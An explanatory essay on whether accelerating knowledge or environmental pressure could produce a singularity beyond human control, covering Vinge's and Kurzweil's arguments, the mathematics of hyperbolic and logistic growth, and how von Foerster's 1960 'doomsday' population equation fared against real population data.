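# Whether accelerating knowledge or environmental stress leads to a singularity beyond human control

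## What the singularity thesis claims

The singularity thesis is the claim that accelerating change will pass a point beyond which human knowledge and tools cannot influence events. Its two versions differ over what is accelerating. In the knowledge version, knowledge and technology grow faster because each advance makes the next one easier, until machines, or people with technically enhanced minds, take over invention and everyone else can no longer follow it. In the environmental version, people put growing pressure on resources, climate and ecosystems until some natural system breaks down, and the damage then continues whatever anyone does.

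Optimists mostly hold the knowledge version and pessimists the environmental one, but not always. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", expected it to come from technology but listed human extinction among the possible results. The two camps tend to see each other as rivals. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) report that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters expect technology to transform human civilisation before the middle of this century. They count among the critics futurists who instead foresee a global economic and ecological collapse, a scenario best known from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on computer models of the world's future. Both camps nevertheless describe accelerating change that leads to a break.

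### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers. They had talked about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

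Ulam gave no date and no mechanism, and because the sentence is his own summary, nobody can tell whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Later writers have made the remark much more definite. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* prints the sentence as something von Neumann said, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, calls it a forecast. Eden also thinks the term comes from black holes, not mathematics. That fits Ulam's sentence poorly, because "essential singularity" is a textbook term in complex analysis (for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value), and the phrase "black hole" only became common in the late 1960s. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians talking in the 1950s, so they probably had the mathematical term in mind.

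Von Neumann published his own view of accelerating technology, and it includes both drivers. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that faster machines had done little to shorten the time that large undertakings take, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. Speed had instead widened the area that each undertaking affects, which cannot grow beyond the size of the earth. He added that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He took this as a sign that people could learn to steer the climate, and worried more about nuclear war between states too small for their weapons. He thought that nobody could say how the crisis would end, but that people could still influence events. The closing passage, available in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, recommends a long run of small,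 correct decisions, made day by day or year by year.

Vinge wrote in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). He made the case more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The essay names four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge argued that on every route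 a greater mind speeds up progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter timescale. The statistician I. J. Good had made this argument about machines in 1965. Vinge defined the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge thought Ulam's obituary described a different idea, since he read von Neumann as still having ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge also described how the prediction could fail. If the brain turned out to have far more computing power than most experts assumed, engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware. Hardware performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s, and the runaway would never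 begin. Vinge wrote that people would probably see the result as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

### Three meanings that people run together

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". In one of them, it is the moment when growth starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Some critics would rather drop the word. But most of the confusion comes from writers switching between three ideas, often within a paragraph.

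A finite-time singularity is a time at which an equation gives an infinite value, which shows that the equation must fail before then. For example, a coin spinning down on a table wobbles faster and faster, and in an idealised equation the rate of wobble becomes infinite at a definite instant. The real coin rattles and lies flat. The equation describes the coin well until shortly before that instant, when effects it leaves out become important. Sandberg makes the same point about growth models, which may fit present growth closely but later stop applying. He quotes earlier work, according to which the singularities in such models "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

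A prediction horizon is the point beyond which present models cannot predict what will happen, whether or not people can still act. Vinge defines the singularity as such a horizon, and the black-hole comparison fits this sense best because nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens inside it.

Loss of control is a state in which no available human action can change the course of a process in the way intended. Vinge's essay also describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge later softens this considerably. He writes that people cannot prevent the singularity, but they set it off and, like someone who starts an avalanche, have some freedom over the initial conditions.

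None of these implies either of the others. The coin's equation has a finite-time singularity, yet anyone can predict that the coin will end up flat, and anyone can stop it with a finger. A driver in thick fog has a prediction horizon a few metres ahead but working brakes. Paddlers in a canoe too close to a waterfall to escape have lost control but know what comes next. No quantity becomes infinite for the driver or the paddlers. Unpredictability does not require growth either. Transpolitica cites an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an influence too small to measure determines which valley the rock falls into.

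Some proponents of the knowledge version expect acceleration but deny that there is a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity writers into three schools. One holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict where it is going, while Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that such prediction is impossible.

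*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. According to the paper, a strong singularity brings every other kind with it, since a quantity approaching infinity passes every finite value. This holds for thresholds of machine intelligence, such as "more intelligent than a person". It does not establish that machines would be "beyond anyone's control" without a further premise about how much intelligence takes control away. By Sandberg's account, few if any people find it plausible that machine intelligence would really approach infinity.

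### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Simple mathematics determines whether a curve has a singular date. Here x is the quantity that grows, t is time, a is a constant, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its equation is dx/dt = ax, and x doubles in a time of 0.69/a. At 2 percent a year, x doubles every 35 years, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million. No date on the curve is special. Exponential graphs seem to have a "knee" where they turn sharply upwards, but its position depends on the scale of the graph. If the graph ends a hundred years earlier and the vertical axis is rescaled to match, the knee also appears a hundred years earlier.

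In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The simplest equation for it is dx/dt = ax², in which the percentage rate is ax, so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is x = 1/(a(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. Because x is inversely proportional to the time left until T, each doubling takes half of that time. If x grows at 2 percent a year now, T is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12 and a half, and the third a little over six. After ten doublings, x is about a thousand times its present size and T is 18 days away. At T the equation gives infinity, which is the finite-time singularity.

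Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K), where a is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks and growth slows towards zero. With a ceiling of 100, a starting value of 1 and a rate of 2 percent, the quantity first doubles after about 35 years, as it would without a ceiling. It reaches 50 after about 230 years, roughly when an unlimited exponential would pass 100. Going from 50 to 75 takes another 55 years, and the quantity never quite reaches 100.

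All three curves can start at the same size and practically the same speed:

| Growth from x = 1 at about 2 percent a year | x doubles | x reaches 8 | x reaches 1,000 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, dx/dt = ax | year 35 | year 104 | year 345 | grows for ever, finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic, dx/dt = ax² | year 25 | year 44 | 18 days before year 50 | infinite at year 50 |
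| Logistic, dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K), K = 100 | year 35 | year 108 | never | levels off at 100 |

The exponential and logistic curves are almost the same for the first century, so past growth does not show which curve applies unless the ceiling is already close.

The hyperbolic equation does not need the square to reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg discusses a general form in which knowledge, x, grows at a speed proportional to x raised to some power φ. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1, but if φ is even slightly above 1, as it is whenever knowledge production has economies of scale, x becomes infinite at a finite date. Some growth economists choose equations that rule this out because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is the wrong lesson, since a simple model can be right about the next few decades without holding for all time, and something the model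 leaves out may interrupt this growth before the infinite date. That seems fair, but if something must interrupt it, the equation cannot be used to predict when that will happen or whether the change will be gentle.

Growth can also be faster than exponential and still have no singular date. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, and x becomes enormous very quickly but stays finite at every date.

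### What a singularity needs besides growth

Exponential growth alone has no singular point. An argument that goes from a steady percentage growth rate to a singularity therefore needs another assumption, which may be that growth becomes faster than exponential, that the growing quantity crosses a real-world threshold, or that there is a limit to how fast people can respond.

A pressure can reach a threshold while growing at an ordinary rate. If it grows by 2 percent a year and now stands at half of what a natural system can bear, it will reach the limit in 35 years, and its curve will look no different at that point. A 1979 model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg describes, shows how a threshold can replace the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. The model links population, technology and non-renewable resources, and its population grows hyperbolically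 at first. If resources run down before recycling takes hold, growth stops and population probably falls afterwards. The model has crises in which it switches from one pattern of growth to another, possibly within a very short time, but nothing in it ever becomes infinite.

The limit on people's response depends instead on how fast a quantity grows compared with how fast people can respond. Response time is the time people and institutions need to notice a change, decide, and act with effect. If it is ten years, a quantity that doubles every 35 years grows by 22 percent while people respond, which they can probably cope with, but one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Both curves are exponential and neither has a singular date, yet in the second case the facts behind a decision are badly out of date by the time it takes effect. Under hyperbolic growth, the time left before the singular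 date eventually becomes shorter than any response time. Von Neumann's remark about fixed human reaction times is an early form of this argument. It implies that the outcome depends as much on institutions, which can prepare, as on the curve.

### The parts of a singularity hypothesis

Because there are many competing accounts of the singularity, Eden and colleagues looked for what they have in common. They settled on two features: the acceleration of some quantity, and a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. They treat the two together as necessary and sufficient for an essay to be about a technological singularity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, splits this into three parts. A singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that its growth accelerates, and claim that the accelerated growth leads to a discontinuity. Separating these parts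 makes it easier to see where a given argument is weak.

For the knowledge version the quantity may be the intelligence of machines, the computing power that a dollar buys (the inventor Ray Kurzweil's choice), or economic output. Computing power per dollar is easy to measure and machine intelligence is not, and a steep curve for one is only indirect evidence about the other. Whether growth accelerates depends on how it is measured. Thorstad points out that growth rates usually mean percentage rates, and on that measure an exponential curve does not accelerate. It accelerates only in absolute terms, adding more units each year than the last. Exponential growth can also be too slow for advocates, many of whom envisage machines at least a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years with a doubling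 every two years. This is why most models of an intelligence explosion, a sharp speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research, use hyperbolic growth. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

The discontinuity is the part of the thesis that people most often take for granted, though it is possible to accept acceleration and still reject the singularity. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts both acceleration and the arrival of superintelligence but denies that they amount to a break. On a cosmic scale, he argues, they would be one more step in a long series of increasingly complex systems.

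The environmental version also fits the three-part form from *Singularity Hypotheses*, although the form was not designed for it and Eden's later definition, which adds superintelligence as a requirement, would exclude it. Its quantity is a pressure such as resource use or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which needs to accelerate only in the weaker, absolute sense. Its discontinuity is either the crossing of a tipping point, beyond which a system's change sustains itself without further outside pressure, or overshoot, which is growth past a sustainable limit because the signal to stop arrives too late or people act on it too late.

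Supporters of the two versions therefore have to prove different things. Supporters of the environmental version can assume ordinary growth of a percent or two a year, but they have to show that the limit exists, that crossing it is irreversible and that people will react too late. Supporters of the knowledge version can't appeal to an outside limit. They have to show either that knowledge feeds back on itself strongly enough to grow faster than exponentially for long enough to matter, or that machines overtaking human intelligence would be a break in itself, even if the growth leading to it were smooth.

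## The population curve that pointed to November 2026

Optimists and pessimists can both start from the same equation, which *Science* published in November 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The paper's first author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois who wrote it with two of his students. He also helped to found cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that people who can communicate get better at overcoming limits as their numbers rise, so the population grows faster and faster. Optimists can read this as the reason technology has always kept up with population, while pessimists can read it as a curve that becomes impossible within a lifetime.

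### From coalitions to a date

The derivation starts with a population that has unlimited food and no enemies. Its growth rate, a, is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population N grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The simplest version of that assumption gives the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

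Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well enough to cooperate, since each plays against all the others. People, however, can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. Each new member then makes the coalition more versatile, which weakens environmental hazards and improves living conditions. On this view, a should rise with N. As evidence, they briefly cited the long build-up of social organisation, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication.

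They wrote the assumption as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. The population then grows at the speed

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Moving every N to one side and integrating gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is the constant of integration. As N grows, the left-hand side shrinks, and it can only reach zero, at t = t₀, if N is infinite. Rearranging gives the formula

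N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

in which K stands for (k/a₀)^k. The authors called t₀ "doomsday". The percentage growth rate at any moment is k divided by the time left. If k equals 1, this is the simple hyperbolic growth of the previous section, in which each doubling takes half of the remaining time.

To find the three constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, a span of about 100 generations, and threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another. They used world totals because migration and local disasters largely cancel out in them. The best fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009, and K = 1.79 × 10¹¹. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the number of people alive multiplied by the number of years left until late 2026 is always roughly 190 billion.

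The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, although astronomers of the authors' day thought the universe was only 24 billion years old. Their explanation was that the assumption loses its meaning for creatures that could not communicate.

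### Optimists, pessimists and the "peoplo-stat"

Under the heading "Optimists versus Pessimists?", the paper describes optimists who welcome population growth because it brings more customers, voters or souls, and who trust food technology and industry to keep pace. The pessimists worry about the depletion of natural resources and the "irreversible poisoning of our biosphere", and expect technology to fall behind.

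On the question of technology, von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists. Population had stayed close to one curve for two thousand years, through several technological revolutions, so people had evidently always found the means to feed themselves. The authors expected this "principle of adequate technology" to hold for at least three more generations. For the pessimists they had a grim correction: our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". In their account the danger comes from the success of technology. They concluded that optimists must be "Malthusians at heart", quietly hoping that something will eventually stop the growth. (Thomas Malthus was the English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow its food supply.)

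They proposed controlling the population deliberately. Since people now shape most of their environment, they wrote, there is no need to wait for famine to limit the population. Their "peoplo-stat" would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, and they thought the choice of level mattered much less than finding a way to keep it constant. Births would have to match deaths, and since nobody wants shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 value, or just over two children per family. The paper mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the measures others had suggested, and warns that control would get harder every year. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster considered such taxes comparatively painless and did not believe the population would literally become infinite.

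The choice of 13 November was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall around 13 November, but its margin of error is five and a half years either way, so the exact day is meaningless.

It is harder to settle how much else was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes how the paper's absurdity made it both a sensation and a puzzle. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly revealed the joke. MacEachern found in the archive that von Foerster once drafted a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning at the last minute that the letter was itself a joke. He found no evidence there that von Foerster wanted coercion. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's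 "doomsday" equation*, argues that the date was tongue-in-cheek and that the point was self-regulation. Rocha is probably right about the intent. But von Foerster and his co-authors also made a claim about what drives population growth, with an equation and error bars, and that claim can be tested whatever the tone.

### The test

Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. A year later, Harold Dorn remarked in the same journal that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

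Dorn was wrong about that. The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with rounded estimates of the actual population. The dates when the world reached four and five billion come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last figure is a United Nations estimate that Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reported in July 2026, the nearest thing to a count for the day itself.

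| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula gives. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population ahead of the formula as late as 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it fell behind from around 1993. The two dates agree to within a year, and so does the table, allowing for rounding. After that the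 gap widened quickly, and for 1 January 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people.

However, the theory failed earlier than the population totals suggest. It predicts that the growth rate will keep rising with population. For 1970 the formula gives a rate of 1.7 percent a year, but the actual rate, by Johansen and Sornette's figures, was 2.1 percent, the highest ever. The formula does not reach 2.1 percent until about 1980, when the actual rate was already falling. Population stayed above the curve for another decade or so only because it had grown so quickly after the Second World War. Some demographers date the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, which would mean that the acceleration ended almost as soon as the paper came out.

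### Why the curve bent

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, makes this last point in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), saying that von Foerster got the analysis right just when it stopped being valid. The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that the paper misread the cause of the boom. Better health care and nutrition were helping far more children survive, but families were not having many more of them.

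The equation treats births and deaths as a single number, so it ignores the limits on each. A falling death rate can speed up growth only until few people die young. After that, growth can accelerate only if the birth rate rises, and biology limits how high it can go. The highest national birth rates on record are about 50 births a year per thousand people, so at those rates the world's population would grow by about 5 percent a year even if nobody died. The equation's growth rate passes 5 percent in 2007. By the spring of 2025, the equation has the population doubling in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

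In fact, the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to Kurier. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the causes that researchers name most often: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be sure some children would grow up. The population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children, even if each couple has fewer.

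Better survival first steepened the curve and later helped to flatten it. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a larger coalition brings better living conditions, which in turn bring faster growth. The first half may well be true, but the second stopped holding once people became richer and safer. Shortages of food or space did not cause the slowdown, so the logistic curve, with its environmental ceiling, describes it poorly too. The world birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues asked for, although no central "peoplo-stat" ever existed and families made the change for their own reasons.

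### The idea in economics

In "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993), the American economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation for the equation, based on inventions instead of coalitions. Unlike a field or a tool, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. If each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, twice as many people produce new ideas twice as fast, and everyone benefits from all of them. Kremer also assumed, as Malthus had, that people have more surviving children when output rises, until living standards return to where they started. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, and population grows in step with technology, which gives dN/dt = aN², the same hyperbolic equation.

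Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years, and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. He also tested the theory on groups of people whom rising seas cut off from one another when the last ice age ended. If the theory is right, the larger regions should have moved ahead, since they started with more potential inventors. By about 1500 the Old World was the most densely populated and technically advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it does not depend on fitting a curve to ancient population estimates. Kremer's full model also includes the fall in fertility as incomes rise, so in that model population growth slows and population never becomes infinite.

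Johansen and Sornette also used curves that reach infinity at a finite date, but they interpreted the infinity differently. They fitted the curves to world population from the year 0 to 1998, to world economic output, and to stock-market indices, all of which had grown faster than exponentially. Population curves with the date set at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all fitted tolerably, and a simple curve with the date left free gave 2078. Adding waves that become shorter as the date approaches improved the fit about fourfold and gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They then repeated the fit with data points removed or added, and arrived at their main estimate of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. That margin looks too narrow, because the date moves by two decades depending on the form of the curve and the solution chosen.

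They interpreted 2052 as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as the year the population would become infinite. Real systems, like the spinning coin, smooth out such changes. Since the growth rate had peaked in 1970, they concluded that humanity was already entering the transition. They also believed that no ordinary invention could postpone it, because inventions drive the acceleration. This reading is hard to refute because, on their account, both continued acceleration and the slowdown support it. An ordinary fall in fertility, with no dramatic change afterward, would produce the same data.

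In "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth equation to economic output instead of population. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, over the past twelve thousand years. The equation includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures, and in the middle of that range output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity to mean that the model was leaving something out. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same family of equations could produce either the explosive growth that optimists expect or the collapse that pessimists expect.

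Scott Alexander's 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) gives the simplest account of why von Foerster's forecast failed. Alexander calls it very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, in this account, a larger population produced more technology, which in turn supported a larger population. Around 1960 this feedback loop broke because people in rich countries stopped using extra wealth to have more children. Progress continued, but growth slowed from hyperbolic to something closer to exponential. The loop could resume if wealth could buy machines that do research.

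### How good are the early numbers?

All of these arguments except Kremer's comparison of regions depend on estimates of population or output from before anyone counted them. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued in his 2020 essay "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" that population figures for the distant past are little better than guesses, and too weak to show that growth sped up smoothly as numbers rose. They fit just as well with long stretches of roughly steady growth, separated by a few one-off jumps such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If growth came in jumps, there is no general law linking size to growth rate, and no reason to extend the curve into the future.

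Even Johansen and Sornette note that population statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression model. This is a problem for anyone fitting a smooth curve to them, since some of the smoothness may come from the method that filled the gaps. Von Foerster's formula shows how much the choice of estimates matters. It gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while Johansen and Sornette, using later figures, put the number at about 300 million. Since the 1960 curve typically lay within 7 percent of its data, the early estimates behind it must have been far lower than the ones in use forty years later. The formula describes the last three centuries much better than the seventeen before them, and for 1693 it gives about 570 million, almost exactly the modern estimate.

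### Fossil fuels and a missing peak

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reached the same conclusion with a clearer test. If growth is hyperbolic, the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date of the singularity. A straight line is much easier to recognize than a curve that is steep enough. Yakovenko plotted 1/N from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population grew almost exponentially until about 3000 BCE, taking some three thousand years to triple, and then growth sped up gradually. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the points follow a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. So population growth has been hyperbolic, but only for about three centuries of human history.

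Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, the carbon dioxide in the air rose almost exactly in proportion to population, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. His model has two quantities that reinforce each other: population, and a "fitness" that represents knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards. For the period after 1700, he measures fitness by the excess carbon dioxide in the air. The knowledge and environmental versions of the singularity thesis therefore share a variable as well as a curve, since the same number represents both human capability and human impact on the atmosphere. But the correlation is weak evidence that fossil fuels caused the change, because any two things that rose steeply over the same three centuries will track each other closely. Kremer's inventors or Spears's surviving children would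 fit the same line.

After 2000 the points leave the line. To describe this, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from physics that follows the hyperbola at first and then turns round:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

Here C is a constant, t₀ is 2030, and τ, which he fitted at 32 years, sets how early the curve starts to bend. The curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. He expected a turn because the time scale of population growth had shrunk from thousands of years to about the length of a human life, and could not shrink much further.

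The world seems to have already passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The UN estimate for July 2026 is about 8.3 billion. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko fitted run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in mid-2023 and, at roughly 70 million more people a year, would also have passed 8.23 billion by mid-2026. In February 2026, Yakovenko's research page still had the heading *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. He had written that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. That is fair for the hyperbola but not for the peak, because his formula puts the maximum at the singular date whatever the data near it look like. In the 1990s, the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola with a formula that levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects it because it has the yearly increase in population peaking in 2030,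 when that increase had already peaked decades earlier. This is a good objection to Kapitza's formula, but it does not show that Yakovenko's own is right.

Demographers, who work from births and deaths by age, expect a later and higher peak than Yakovenko does. The UN projection that Kurier reported in July 2026 has the population reaching 10.3 billion in the 2080s. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, includes a low-fertility case in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion by 2053. The UN has been lowering its forecasts, and Yakovenko expects it to keep lowering them. But even in the low-fertility case, the population peaks more than twenty years later than in his forecast, with about 700 million more people.

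## The case from accelerating technology

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when richer families stopped having more children. The best-known argument for a singularity rests on technology, whose growth birth rates do not limit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology is an evolutionary process, like life, in which people use the tools from one stage to build the next. Better tools shorten the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further.

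### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually reaches a limit, so its growth follows a logistic S-curve. He claims that people then switch to another method, and that the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. His main example is computing, which moved from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

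Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2000, so growth was faster than exponential. His model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = aW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get shrinking doubling times, he adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes growth doubly exponential. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. That assumption also prevents the model from reaching infinity in finite time, because it fixes the power φ in Sandberg's equation at 1.

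Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, around 2023. A top consumer graphics card then cost about $1,600 and performed some 80 trillion standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought roughly one four-hundredth of what he predicted. Using low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but does not close it. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, which supports his argument about successive S-curves, but the doubling time stopped shrinking.

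Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that small S-curves combine into a larger one with its own ceiling. The small curves are longest in the middle of the large one and shortest near its ends. On this view, product generations that keep getting shorter can mean that a technology is nearly exhausted, where Kurzweil would see acceleration. Evidence of the ceiling also arrives late. By Modis's calculation, an S-curve has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling before it falls 15 percent short of the matching exponential, and by then only about sevenfold growth remains.

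This is a good warning about exponentials, but Modis's own predicted ceilings have held up poorly. He took the shortening lives of Windows versions after Windows XP as a sign that the technology would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012, yet Microsoft later kept Windows 10 for six years before replacing it, longer than XP. He expected internet use outside America and the European Union to stall for a while at 33 percent of people, but by the mid-2020s more than two-thirds of the world was online. His method predicts a world population that levels off below ten billion when he uses twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion by the year 2700 when he uses data since the time of Christ, a figure he admits could be off by 75 percent. Kurzweil concedes that matter and energy set a limit, which he expects to matter within a couple of centuries, so he and Modis disagree only about when growth will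 level off.

### The dates, and why he expects a merger

Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at every task by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expects that merging with the machines will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, and he calls this the singularity.

His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates but describes a different route to the first. In 2001 he thought the best way to get the software of intelligence was to scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design, and that by about 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would do the scanning from inside. By 2024 he could point to neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, without a brain scan. He still expects the tiny robots to merge people with computers, by connecting their brains to them in the 2030s.

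Kurzweil answers the fear of losing control with the merger of humans and machines. He accepts that progress will get "out of our control" if "our" means people as they are now. A thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster, would do a millennium's work in a year and use some of it to make themselves faster still. Nobody with an ordinary brain could follow. But Kurzweil thinks that civilisation is already part human and part machine, and that the new minds will derive from human ones, so we will still be in charge after 2045. He predicts that the superhuman minds will attentively serve people who refuse enhancement, and will need only a trivial part of their power to do so.

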